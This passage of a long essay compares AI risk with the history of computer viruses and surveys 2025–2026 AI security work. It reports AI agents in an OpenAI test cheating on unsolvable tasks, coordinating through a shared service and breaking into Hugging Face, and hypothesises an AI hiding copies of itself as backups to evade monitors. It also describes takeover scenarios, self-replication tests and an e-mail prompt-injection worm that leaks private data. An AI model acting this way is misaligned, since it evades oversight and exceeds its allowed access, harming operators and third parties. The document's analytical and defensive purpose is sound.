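Buterin set out a programme he called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wanted people to speed up the development of technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as better vaccines, secure software and tools for judging whether information is true. He also wanted to avoid giving one company or government control of the defences. Unlike many people who favour fast technological progress, he took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously.

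In 2025 he applied the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In it, people build superhuman AI by 2027. In the worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world by 2030 and releases a dozen germs that spread quietly in major cities. It waits until they have infected almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones.

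Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the leading AI in this story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. The same scenario has scientists curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He thought that a world with such medicine would also have much better protection against germs, and suggested three measures that might work together:

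- cleaner air, through ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light, which might cut transmission by a factor of 4;
- continuous testing that tells people within hours that they are infected, so that they can stay away from others, for a factor of 3;
- even crude ways of strengthening the immune system, for a factor of 1.5.

Multiplying these gives a factor of 18, and Buterin estimated 10 to 20 overall. He thought this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. A person with measles is usually estimated to infect about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 reduces that to between 0.7 and 1, so measles would just about die out, but it would still spread if the factor were 10, which leaves between 1.2 and 1.8. Buterin's claim about measles therefore holds only in the upper part of his range. A factor of 10 would be more than enough to stop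 a disease that each person passes to 3 others.

An attacker could also expose many people directly. Suppose a million people breathe in a germ, and every two infected people pass it to one more on average. The outbreak would infect about two million people in total. That would be terrible, but nearly everyone would survive, whereas the scenario depends on a germ that reaches almost the whole population unnoticed.

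Buterin was also optimistic about software security. If everyone has AI that is good at finding flaws, developers can use it to fix their own code before release. He expected some flaws to remain in unimportant programs and where people find it hard to specify what they want, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He acknowledged that many computer security experts were less hopeful, but argued that if even the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, could not produce secure code, superintelligence must be less powerful than the scenario depicts.

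This is a good argument that secure code is possible in the scenario, but not that defenders would have it in time, because those 100 million copies are not working for them.

Buterin wrote that his defences would work only if Consensus-1 did not control all the world's police and other physical security, could not break into every country's defences at once, and did not control information so thoroughly that people no longer wanted to defend themselves. To help meet the last condition, he proposed giving people AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly less intelligent adviser on their side. He admitted that getting everyone to use one would be very difficult, but thought it might be enough to protect politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

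All of these conditions require power to be spread widely enough that no single AI gets far ahead. Buterin therefore opposed a race to give one trusted company or country the lead, since nobody could resist its AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He also thought superintelligent AI would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and suggested a treaty on the most advanced hardware to slow it down. His position is between Joy's and Kurzweil's, because he wanted to delay the danger as well as build defences.

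### A digital immune system

Some people who share this outlook have proposed a "digital immune system" of defensive AI, similar to the one IBM developed against computer viruses in the 1990s. One layer of AI systems would protect particular targets, such as computer networks, laboratories and power grids. Another would test new AI models before release and monitor their behaviour afterwards. A third would help officials interpret alarms and decide what to do.

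Suppose an AI that manages deliveries for a large company passes its safety tests but later hides copies of itself on the computers of the company's partners, labelled as backups. A network monitor detects some unusual logins, and another program detects that several partners are using more computing power than they can explain. Neither finding would alarm anyone on its own, but a third program compares them and finds the connection, and people shut the AI down before it has spread far.

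Layers like these would probably catch many failures, because an AI that fools one monitor may still leave traces that another can detect. IBM's method of working out a cure would be harder to copy, because it depended on a virus infecting decoy programs in a laboratory. A sufficiently capable AI might realise it was in a laboratory and behave well until it was outside.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar policy conclusion from a much less alarmed view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they doubted that superintelligence was a useful way to think about the future, and recommended resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. They thought trying to limit control of powerful AI to a few people or organisations would create single points of failure.

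### Can people trust the defender?

Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, raised the most awkward objection in the 2019 debate while summarising what he took Russell to mean. Defensive robots could make people worse off, because they would have weapons and could end up with the wrong goals. Kurzweil made a similar point with his example of the nuclear attack. Antivirus software had raised a narrower version of this problem, since officials worried about who might control the software, not that it might have goals of its own. In 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove antivirus programs from the Russian company Kaspersky, because it feared that Russian intelligence could use them to get into federal computers.

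LeCun replied that defensive AI would be like the police rather than the army, and would have authority only over other AI systems. He also thought AI would be easier to control than people, because engineers can change its goals directly instead of relying on education and laws. If an AI became too clever for people to set its goals properly, he said, they could build an equally powerful AI to set them. He compared this to a training method in which one neural network learns to produce images while another learns to judge them. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that training against a judge that never changes does not work. He was not against the idea, but thought it needed a lot more research.

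LeCun's limit on what the police AI may do is sensible, but the AI might not follow it. An AI that can take over a rogue system's computers could probably take over other computers too.

Bengio suspected that LeCun would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of getting an AI's goals right, while Russell would not. If developers build 1,000 very powerful AIs, each with an independent 99.9 percent chance of being safe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 63 percent. LeCun could fairly say that this is why people need defensive AI, since the other 999 could deal with the faulty one. But the defensive AIs are among the 1,000, and the faulty one may be among those with the most access.

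Bengio pointed out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it is not clear how they could prevent somebody else from building a rogue one.

Buterin gave a better answer than LeCun by proposing defences that need less trust. He wanted people to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. An air filter has no goals of its own, and a program that has been proved correct will keep doing what it was proved to do. However, these defences do not remove the attacker. A rogue AI that failed to get in could keep trying, and somebody would eventually have to track it down.

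### The limits on lawful defenders

A defensive AI has to obey the law if its owners want to stay out of trouble. A hostile AI could break into computers and steal money to pay for its work, but a defensive AI may not steal, or break into a stranger's computer even to delete a hostile program.

Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, fought another worm without such limits. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the earlier worm, Blaster, then deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its author may have meant well, but Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted many networks. It had entered computers without their owners' permission, and administrators had to remove it like any other worm.

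Lawful defenders have advantages of their own, though. They can hire staff openly, ask companies for records and get help from the courts. The Conficker Working Group, for example, persuaded registries around the world to block domain names. Governments could also give defensive AI wider legal powers in an emergency, which would reduce its disadvantage but increase the harm it could do if it had the wrong goals or the wrong owner.

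Defences are also likely to reach poorly run organisations late, as patches did. Buterin agreed that many of his measures would be unrealistic on a short timetable in the world of 2025. But he argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install some lamps, filters and sensors in buildings. This is a fair criticism of the scenario but less convincing as a forecast, because building owners must agree to the work and pay for it, and AI could speed up research on germs long before it speeds up construction.

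### Protecting some targets and leaving others open

Yudkowsky and Soares thought that even a huge defensive effort would probably fail. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they considered two obvious improvements. Governments could require DNA synthesis laboratories to check what they are making, and engineers could overhaul Internet security.

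They expected a superintelligent AI to find a way round both. If American laboratories refused an order, one in another country might accept it for enough money, and a list of known viruses might not catch a new one. They noted that foreign spies could still listen to American officials' calls because of old weaknesses in the telephone network. They thought an AI intelligent enough to fix the whole Internet would almost certainly be dangerous itself. Even if people closed both routes, the rogue AI could start a religion, buy robots to build a secret laboratory, or do something nobody had thought of. They concluded that people should stop such an AI before anyone creates it.

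The force of this objection depends on whether the attacker can choose its route. Suppose there are ten ways to attack, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and defenders reduce nine of them to 1 percent. An attacker that picks a route at random now succeeds about 6 percent of the time, but one that can find the open route still succeeds 50 percent of the time. Protecting nine routes out of ten therefore works very well against many viruses, each written for one route, but may achieve nothing against an AI that can try to work out which route is left.

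Buterin replied that defenders do not need a complete victory, because a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. Suppose an AI values taking over at 100, its present position at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 60 percent, so defences that lower the chance to 50 percent would deter it. But if its owners are about to replace it, its present position might be worth only 5. It would then attack at any chance of success above 5 percent, and the same defences would not deter it.

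An attack that is likely to fail would warn people about the danger, if they survived it. Deterrence therefore works best against a successful and patient AI, while weaker AIs with little to lose are more likely to attack and give defenders some practice.

No list of defences could satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, because they assumed an AI that can always find a route its opponents have overlooked. If such an AI exists, they are right almost by definition. Buterin did not deny that it would be extremely dangerous, but he thought people could influence how far the leading AI gets ahead of everyone else. Much of their disagreement is about the size of that lead, a question that evidence from computer viruses cannot settle.

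### The step at which the analogy changes

Antivirus researchers were more intelligent than any virus. They could take a virus apart, or run it repeatedly in a simulated computer. Some malicious programs, including Conficker, behaved differently if they detected a simulated computer, and some viruses altered their own code, but they did so only in ways their authors had planned. Once defenders found a method that worked, it kept working until a person wrote new code. For example, Conficker's author responded when defenders blocked domain names, but the copies already on people's computers could not invent a response.

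Computer-virus writers and defenders were people of roughly equal intelligence, and the viruses were only their writers' tools. If people use AI as a tool in the same way, defences may well continue to develop alongside the danger. A capable rogue AI would be both the program that spreads and the author who redesigns it, so it could change its plan during an attack. If it were also more intelligent than the defenders, it could anticipate their response, which no virus ever did.

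Kurzweil probably went too far when he said that greater intelligence will always find a way. No amount of intelligence will beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, because the game is simple enough to play perfectly. Some defences are meant to limit an attacker in a similar way, for example by disconnecting a machine from every network or proving that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Intelligence gives a much greater advantage when a defence depends on someone's judgement, such as whether to believe a message or whether an AI is telling the truth about its aims.

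Much criminal misuse of AI fits the virus record well. Defenders can use similar AI, often have more computing power, and can learn from failed attacks. Crude rogue programs fit it too. An AI that copies itself but hides badly would resemble the Morris worm, and investigators could capture and study a copy. The record is less useful when people misuse AI to make a pathogen. Although the attackers are still human, infected people are much harder to treat than computers are to repair.

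LeCun's argument is most promising in the intermediate case, where a rogue AI is about as capable as the defenders' own AI. Defenders could have far more computers, but they would have to trust the systems running on them. The analogy helps least if the hostile AI is the most capable in the world. Defenders could not then send a smarter AI after it, and would have to rely on numbers, physical limits and whatever protection they had already built.

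## 2025–2026: AI that finds software flaws, and whether repairs keep up

LeCun, Buterin and Yudkowsky were mostly arguing about AI systems that did not exist yet. In computer security, where the analogy began, attackers and defenders were using AI by 2025, so there is some evidence about which side it helps. AI has made vulnerabilities far easier to find, but writing and installing patches has not sped up nearly as much.

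### Automatic repair in 2025

DARPA, the agency that set up CERT after the Morris worm, finished a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams had built systems that look for vulnerabilities and write patches without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, or 68 percent of those planted, up from 25 percent in the semi-final a year earlier. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

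The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 were for Java programs. Six of the 18 flaws were in C, the older language in which most operating systems are written, and the teams supplied no patches for those.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, but a task could be as small as proving that a flaw existed. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 patches (43 for planted flaws and 11 for real ones). This is a high estimate because it includes spending on failed attempts and on flaws that several teams patched separately. Even so, it is far less than the hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies sometimes pay outsiders just to report a serious flaw.

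Other systems were already searching software that people use. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a flaw that Google's AI system, Big Sleep, found in SQLite, a widely used database program. Human reviewers had missed the flaw, and programmers patched it before it reached a released version. By August 2025, Big Sleep had found dozens more flaws in open-source programs. In June 2025, a system from the company XBOW topped the American rankings on HackerOne, a website that passes reports of flaws to companies, after submitting more than 1,000 reports in a few months.

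Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron collected these results, along with a list of attacks, in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security. In July, Ukrainian investigators had found a Russian program that used a language model to generate its commands as it ran. In August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a criminal had used Claude throughout an extortion operation, including to decide how much money to demand. Later, in November, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it believed AI had largely run, the first such campaign it knew of. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few.

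None of these attacks did damage on the scale of NotPetya. But Anthropic could report on the two involving Claude only because the attackers used its service. Someone who runs a freely available model on a private computer leaves the developer no record, so the number of known cases is probably a poor guide to the total.

### Early access for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model which it said could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before criminals had a comparable tool.

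Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs two simulated multi-step attacks on computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the project's first weeks, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. Real networks may be harder to attack because they may have staff who notice intruders and respond.

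Some specialists doubted that Mythos was exceptional. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejected the common belief that it was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic would not release details for others to check. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, the company that came third in DARPA's contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that Mythos was "very cool" but that people in his field had been familiar with such capabilities for a while. If these specialists are right, Glasswing gave defenders a smaller head start than Anthropic claimed, because attackers could already do much of the same work with other models.

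In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic hoped to use that time to win "a permanent advantage for defenders". That year OpenAI also restricted the strongest functions of its GPT-6 Astra model, which it treated as having reached Critical, the top level on its own scale of cyber danger.

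In early antivirus work, a programmer with a PC and a copy of a virus could take the virus apart, and nobody had to withhold tools from the public. Kurzweil thought this equal access was one reason the defenders had done well. In 2026, defenders had a lead only while the developer of the best model kept it from the public and gave them access. Withholding a model is a mild, temporary form of relinquishment, so Glasswing combined the two remedies that Joy and Kurzweil had argued over, relinquishment and defence.

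The lead would also end as soon as someone else published an equally capable model. Anthropic could not prevent that, however careful it was with its own model.

The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explained that by August customers could have the newer Mythos 5 scan their code, but they received only its findings and could not use the model themselves. In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with three levels of vetted access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at simulated attacks. Safeguards stopped all 50 for an ordinary user. Four succeeded with the basic access meant for defenders, and 34 succeeded with the access meant for professional testers, who try to break into a client's network with permission.

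The safeguards evidently work, at least against a user who makes no effort to get round them. They also prevent a defender with basic access from testing a network as thoroughly as an attacker who has an unrestricted model of the same ability. Individual researchers could not apply for the testers' level, and the company reviewed applicants for the highest level together with the US government. Kurzweil had praised a field in which nobody needed a certificate to work on defences, but access to its most useful tools now requires something very like a certificate.

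### How many flaws get fixed

Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source programs for flaws, and it publishes a running count of what happens to the flaws they find. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list for security specialists, preserved the May count, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November count.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
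| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers, the people who look after each program, patched about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the list even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Anthropic had expected to have six to 12 months, counting from June, before other companies caught up. Much of that time had passed, and only one in eight reported flaws had a patch.

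The backlog looks worse than it is because many of the reports are recent and some are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Outside security firms reviewed another 6,376 possible flaws and confirmed 94 percent as real. However, the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data for billions of devices, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports they had received were not vulnerabilities. Six were minor, and nine were still waiting for a decision.

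These two results do not necessarily conflict. The curl reports came from a service that sends findings out without human review. A report can also correctly identify a mistake in the code but wrongly claim that an attacker could use it. The firms' count of real flaws includes some that maintainers are unlikely to fix because attackers could not use them.

The curl figures come from Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), which gives a much harsher account of the programme. Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with 15 added in the two months to November. It is unclear why the ledger differs so much from Anthropic's headline figure of 629. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has its own interest in the argument, but even by Anthropic's figure, 88 percent of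 the reported flaws have no known patch.

People have done better at repairing flaws in code they own. An owner does not have to persuade a stranger that a flaw is real, and can pay someone to fix it. Companies that used an Anthropic scanning tool on their own programs patched over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch, more than 20 times as many as volunteers had patched in open-source programs by then. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic announced in late November that it had repaired over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

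The figures for Glasswing's partners are harder to interpret. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, which Anthropic considered a large undercount. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data came from only 33 organisations, and that they and others had released over 9,300 patches. That would be about 7 percent of the total if the patches and the flaws cover the same software. But one patch can fix several flaws, and a company that repairs its own online service may not release a patch, so the share of flaws repaired could be much higher.

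### The people who read the reports

Every report needs a person who can judge whether it is correct. OpenSSL, the encryption package that contained Heartbleed, received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month in 2026. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, the project says that just over 400 reports in a year led to 43 published vulnerabilities. Its engineers still had to read the other 90 percent, and showing that nobody can exploit a mistake is often harder than confirming that somebody can.

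If each report takes an engineer one working day, not counting repairs, nine a month would occupy less than half of one person's time, but 70 would need more than three engineers working full-time.

In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg (2026) explains how the problem changed during 2026. He describes the earlier reports as polite, confident and often entirely invented, with crashes that had never happened. curl stopped paying rewards for reports in February. The reports then became much better, but this gave the maintainers more work, because each good report took hours or days to assess, longer than an obvious fake. Once they had confirmed a flaw, they could usually repair it quickly.

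This suggests that AI that writes patches will not be enough to solve the problem. DARPA's contestants took 45 minutes to produce a patch, but curl mainly lacked people who could judge whether a patch was needed.

In July curl stopped accepting security reports so that its maintainers could rest, and it resumed on 3 August, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. Attackers could still read curl's code during the break. Google, which has far more staff, also stopped taking submissions to its reward scheme for open-source flaws on 1 October after receiving too many invalid ones. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

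A trial by Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub suggests a better way to share the work. Their AI system flagged 9,791 possible problems in six open-source projects. Automatic sorting and then review by human specialists reduced these to 99 reports, each sent to the maintainers with a proposed fix. By 15 November the maintainers had repaired 55, more than half, compared with 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The comparison is rough because the projects were different and the trial was small, but filtering out about 99 percent of the system's findings before they reached the maintainers must have helped.

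Money is less of an obstacle than it was after Heartbleed. In August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, made up of credits for using AI. But the maintainers' scarcest resource is experienced people, so companies might do more good by lending their own engineers to curl or OpenSSL.

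### How a patch gives the flaw away

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see roughly where the fault was. With open-source software, the change is public as soon as the programmer makes it. Anyone who has not installed the patch is then easier to attack. This has always been true, but turning a patch into a usable attack once took skill and time. The exploit writers that Ablon and Bogart studied typically needed about three weeks, even once they knew of the flaw.

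AI has shortened that delay. In TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*, Jamie Thomas, an IBM executive, cites public data showing that the time to exploit a vulnerability fell from days to as little as 29 minutes. She adds that the time is sometimes negative, because attackers use a flaw before a patch exists. The typical time is longer than 29 minutes, but a defender who needs two weeks to install a patch is not much safer if the attacker takes two days.

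Programmers can also expose a flaw before releasing any protection. They usually fix it first in the version they are working on, and must then copy the fix into the older versions that people run. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi calls missing copies "backport gaps". These gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article by Anil Madhavapeddy that makes a broader version of this point. Maintainers traditionally keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but AI agents can piece it together from public clues, so the secrecy protects users for less time.

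People who report flaws have responded by giving software makers less time to fix them. They usually published a flaw 90 days after reporting it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, published on 16 November 2026, cut this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the change applies from January 2027. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, will shorten its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

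Both companies gave the same main reason, that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone running another. Keeping a flaw secret for long is not worthwhile if several people may find it independently. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, objected in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic responded by promising to include a patch or a temporary protection with its reports where possible, and by exempting findings that no human had reviewed.

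Even if every maker meets the new deadline, most users will not be safe when it expires. Kumari, in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, reports two studies that IBM and Red Hat cited in October 2026. In one, organisations took 54.81 days on average to fix serious flaws in their applications. In the other, which looked at flaws in components from outside suppliers, it took 358 days until half were fixed. If organisations repair such flaws at a steady rate, the share still open after t days is

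2^(−t/358).

That is 94 percent after 30 days and 84 percent after 90.

### Who is left exposed

Organisations vary widely around these averages. Murphy and Stone distinguish "leading-edge" companies such as Google, which spend heavily on security and can adopt new tools quickly, from "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

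Many of these organisations have escaped serious attack. Murphy and Stone think they were lucky, because skilled attackers were scarce and most small firms were not worth their time. Suppose an attack takes $10,000 worth of expert work and has a one-in-ten chance of yielding $50,000. The expected return is $5,000, which is less than the attack costs, so the attacker leaves the firm alone. If AI does the work for $500, the same attack has an expected profit of $4,500, even though the firm's defences have not changed.

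AI may also let less skilled people attempt attacks, and may remove some of the habits investigators use to recognise an attacker. Murphy and Stone expect fewer attackers to hold back as a result. This weakens one explanation for why the harm from computer viruses has been mild, which is that most people able to do great damage did not want to.

Large companies can fall behind on repairs too. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw. Staff at Equifax, which keeps credit records, patched most of their systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers entered through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Nobody at Equifax noticed until the end of July. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and make a proper list of its software, but it had done neither.

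Hospitals are slower still. Jennifer Roberts, an official at the US government's health research agency, put the average time to patch a vulnerability in health care at 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. The number of flaws open at any time is the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the time taken to fix each one. If one serious flaw a month appears in a hospital's software, it will have about 16 open at a time. If AI triples the rate of discovery and patching does not speed up, it will have about 48. A firm that takes 75 days to patch would go from two or three open flaws to about seven.

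Better tools exist for such organisations. The winners of DARPA's contest released their systems for free, and by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects. But Theori had persuaded fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure to let it search their systems. Some of the others did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and some could not get permission.

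Organisations at the trailing edge do benefit somewhat from repairs made elsewhere. A small firm that keeps its e-mail and files with Google gets Google's repairs without doing anything, and a flaw that Theori removes from Linux will eventually disappear from many devices whose owners have never heard of it. Murphy and Stone accept that some protection spreads this way, but point out that these firms often also have their own software, which no one else will fix.

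### Is the attackers' advantage temporary?

Schneier, Adkins and Evron thought AI could tip the balance further towards attackers at first. They sketched four overlapping phases in which defenders might catch up, though they called all of this speculation. In the first, AI would make individual researchers more productive. In the second, companies would begin to search for flaws routinely. In the third, developers would build the search into how they write software, so that AI repairs flaws before anyone can exploit them. In the fourth, organisations would have AI patch the programs they run without waiting for the makers.

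A year later the first two phases had largely arrived, and the third had begun. Many Glasswing partners were using Mythos to check new code before release. The fourth phase was still a long way off, and the three writers had foreseen some of its difficulties, such as who is liable if a customer's own patch breaks the software. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed that such failures can affect millions of machines at once.

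The number of known vulnerabilities does not show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. VulnCheck counted 100,000 in 2026 by November, more than twice the total for 2025, and Microsoft fixed about 964 in September alone. FOSS Force's *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (2026) argues that much of the rise comes from better searching, not worse software. One flaw that Google found in OpenSSL with the help of AI may have been there for about two decades. Repairing old flaws helps defenders, even though finding them raises the count.

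If the number of flaws is limited, searches should eventually find fewer new ones. That had not happened by November. Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew from 26,153 to 37,966 in eight weeks, but Anthropic was also searching more projects, so the increase is weak evidence of how many flaws remain in any one project. A better test would be to search the same program repeatedly with improving models and see whether the number of new flaws falls.

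The rise in flaws marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, from two to 1,670 between September and November, may be more informative. Anthropic's own models may have found some of these flaws twice, but Garrity thinks other people increasingly found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap helps defenders, but only when people repair the flaws. The more overlap there is, the more likely it is that an attacker already knows about a flaw left open.

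Attackers have so far shown little sign of benefiting much from the flaws Anthropic found. Garrity traced the discovery of 442 published vulnerabilities to the company and knew of only two that anyone had exploited. He took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It is at least as good evidence that defenders had found and fixed the flaws in time, and it doesn't cover flaws that attackers found themselves and kept secret.

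The evidence fits a temporary advantage for attackers better than a lasting one, though not for every defender. Mozilla could search its own browser, fix the flaws it found and send the fixes to users automatically, so its period of extra danger may be short. Volunteers who maintain open-source programs were still falling behind at the end of 2026, although the Microsoft and GitHub trial suggests they could keep up. For a hospital that takes 491 days to install each patch, the attackers' advantage could last as long as people keep finding new flaws. Automatic updates would help, but a hospital has good reason to test a patch before installing it on a machine that keeps a patient alive.

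## 2024–2026: AI agents that copy themselves or act outside their limits

Until 2026, every known serious attack on computers had a person behind it, even when AI did most of the work. In July of that year, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal.

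The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them. They spread through another company's computers without permission and worked together in ways no virus ever had. They were not a virus in Cohen's sense, because they did not copy themselves from machine to machine. Researchers have studied self-copying by AI agents mostly in laboratories.

### Can an AI system copy itself?

The UK's AI Security Institute has separately tested the steps an AI agent would need to take to spread without human help. The agent would have to get money or computing power, obtain a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install them on another machine and keep them running there. The institute's RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, covered these four steps with 20 groups of tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within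 ten attempts in 15 of the groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. It could rent computers and write programs that spread, but it struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably.

In the institute's controlled tests, AI models' success rate on component tasks of this kind rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years.

A score of 60 percent on the parts does not mean a 60 percent chance of doing the whole job. Suppose an agent must complete four steps in a row and gets one try at each. If each step works 5 percent of the time, the agent succeeds about once in 160,000 attempts. If each works 60 percent of the time, it succeeds about once in eight, or roughly 20,000 times as often. An agent that can retry a failed step would do better still.

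The researchers had told the models to attempt these tasks, so the results are not evidence that a model would try to copy itself unasked. They are also weak evidence that an agent could steal a leading model or keep a copy running for long in real conditions, because AI companies guard the weights of their best models and the owners of a computer may notice an intruder and remove it.

### Worms that spread between AI assistants

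A worm can spread among AI systems without copying a model. Language models receive instructions and data as a single stream of text, so an assistant that reads an e-mail may obey a command an outsider has hidden in it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory demonstration called "Here Comes the AI Worm", which co-author Ben Nassi had helped build.

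The researchers sent an e-mail containing hidden instructions to a user with an AI e-mail assistant. When the user later asked the assistant to draft a message, it copied the instructions into the draft, along with private information. Once the user sent the message, the recipient's assistant could repeat the process.

Cohen warned in the 1980s that a virus can spread wherever computers treat shared information as a program. Melissa spread through small programs inside Word documents, but with AI assistants an ordinary sentence may be enough to spread a virus.

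In the demonstration, the user still had to send the infected message, and the spread was "sublinear", so infections did not keep doubling as Slammer's had. The demonstration also did not show the worm exploring a victim's system or receiving new instructions from its author. The worm was closer to an old document virus than to a rogue intelligence, because it had to reproduce a specific text. A filter could search for that text as a virus scanner searches for a signature, at least until somebody wrote a worm that rephrased itself.

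Schneier and his co-authors do not think anyone can fix the underlying weakness in current language models. They recommend assuming that hidden instructions will sometimes get in, and limiting what an assistant can do afterwards. Microsoft took a similar approach after Code Red and Slammer by switching off features most people did not need.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing this, and it meant to keep each agent isolated from the Internet and from the other agents.

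According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them left a request for help in a shared service that supplied software packages, and other agents found it and replied.

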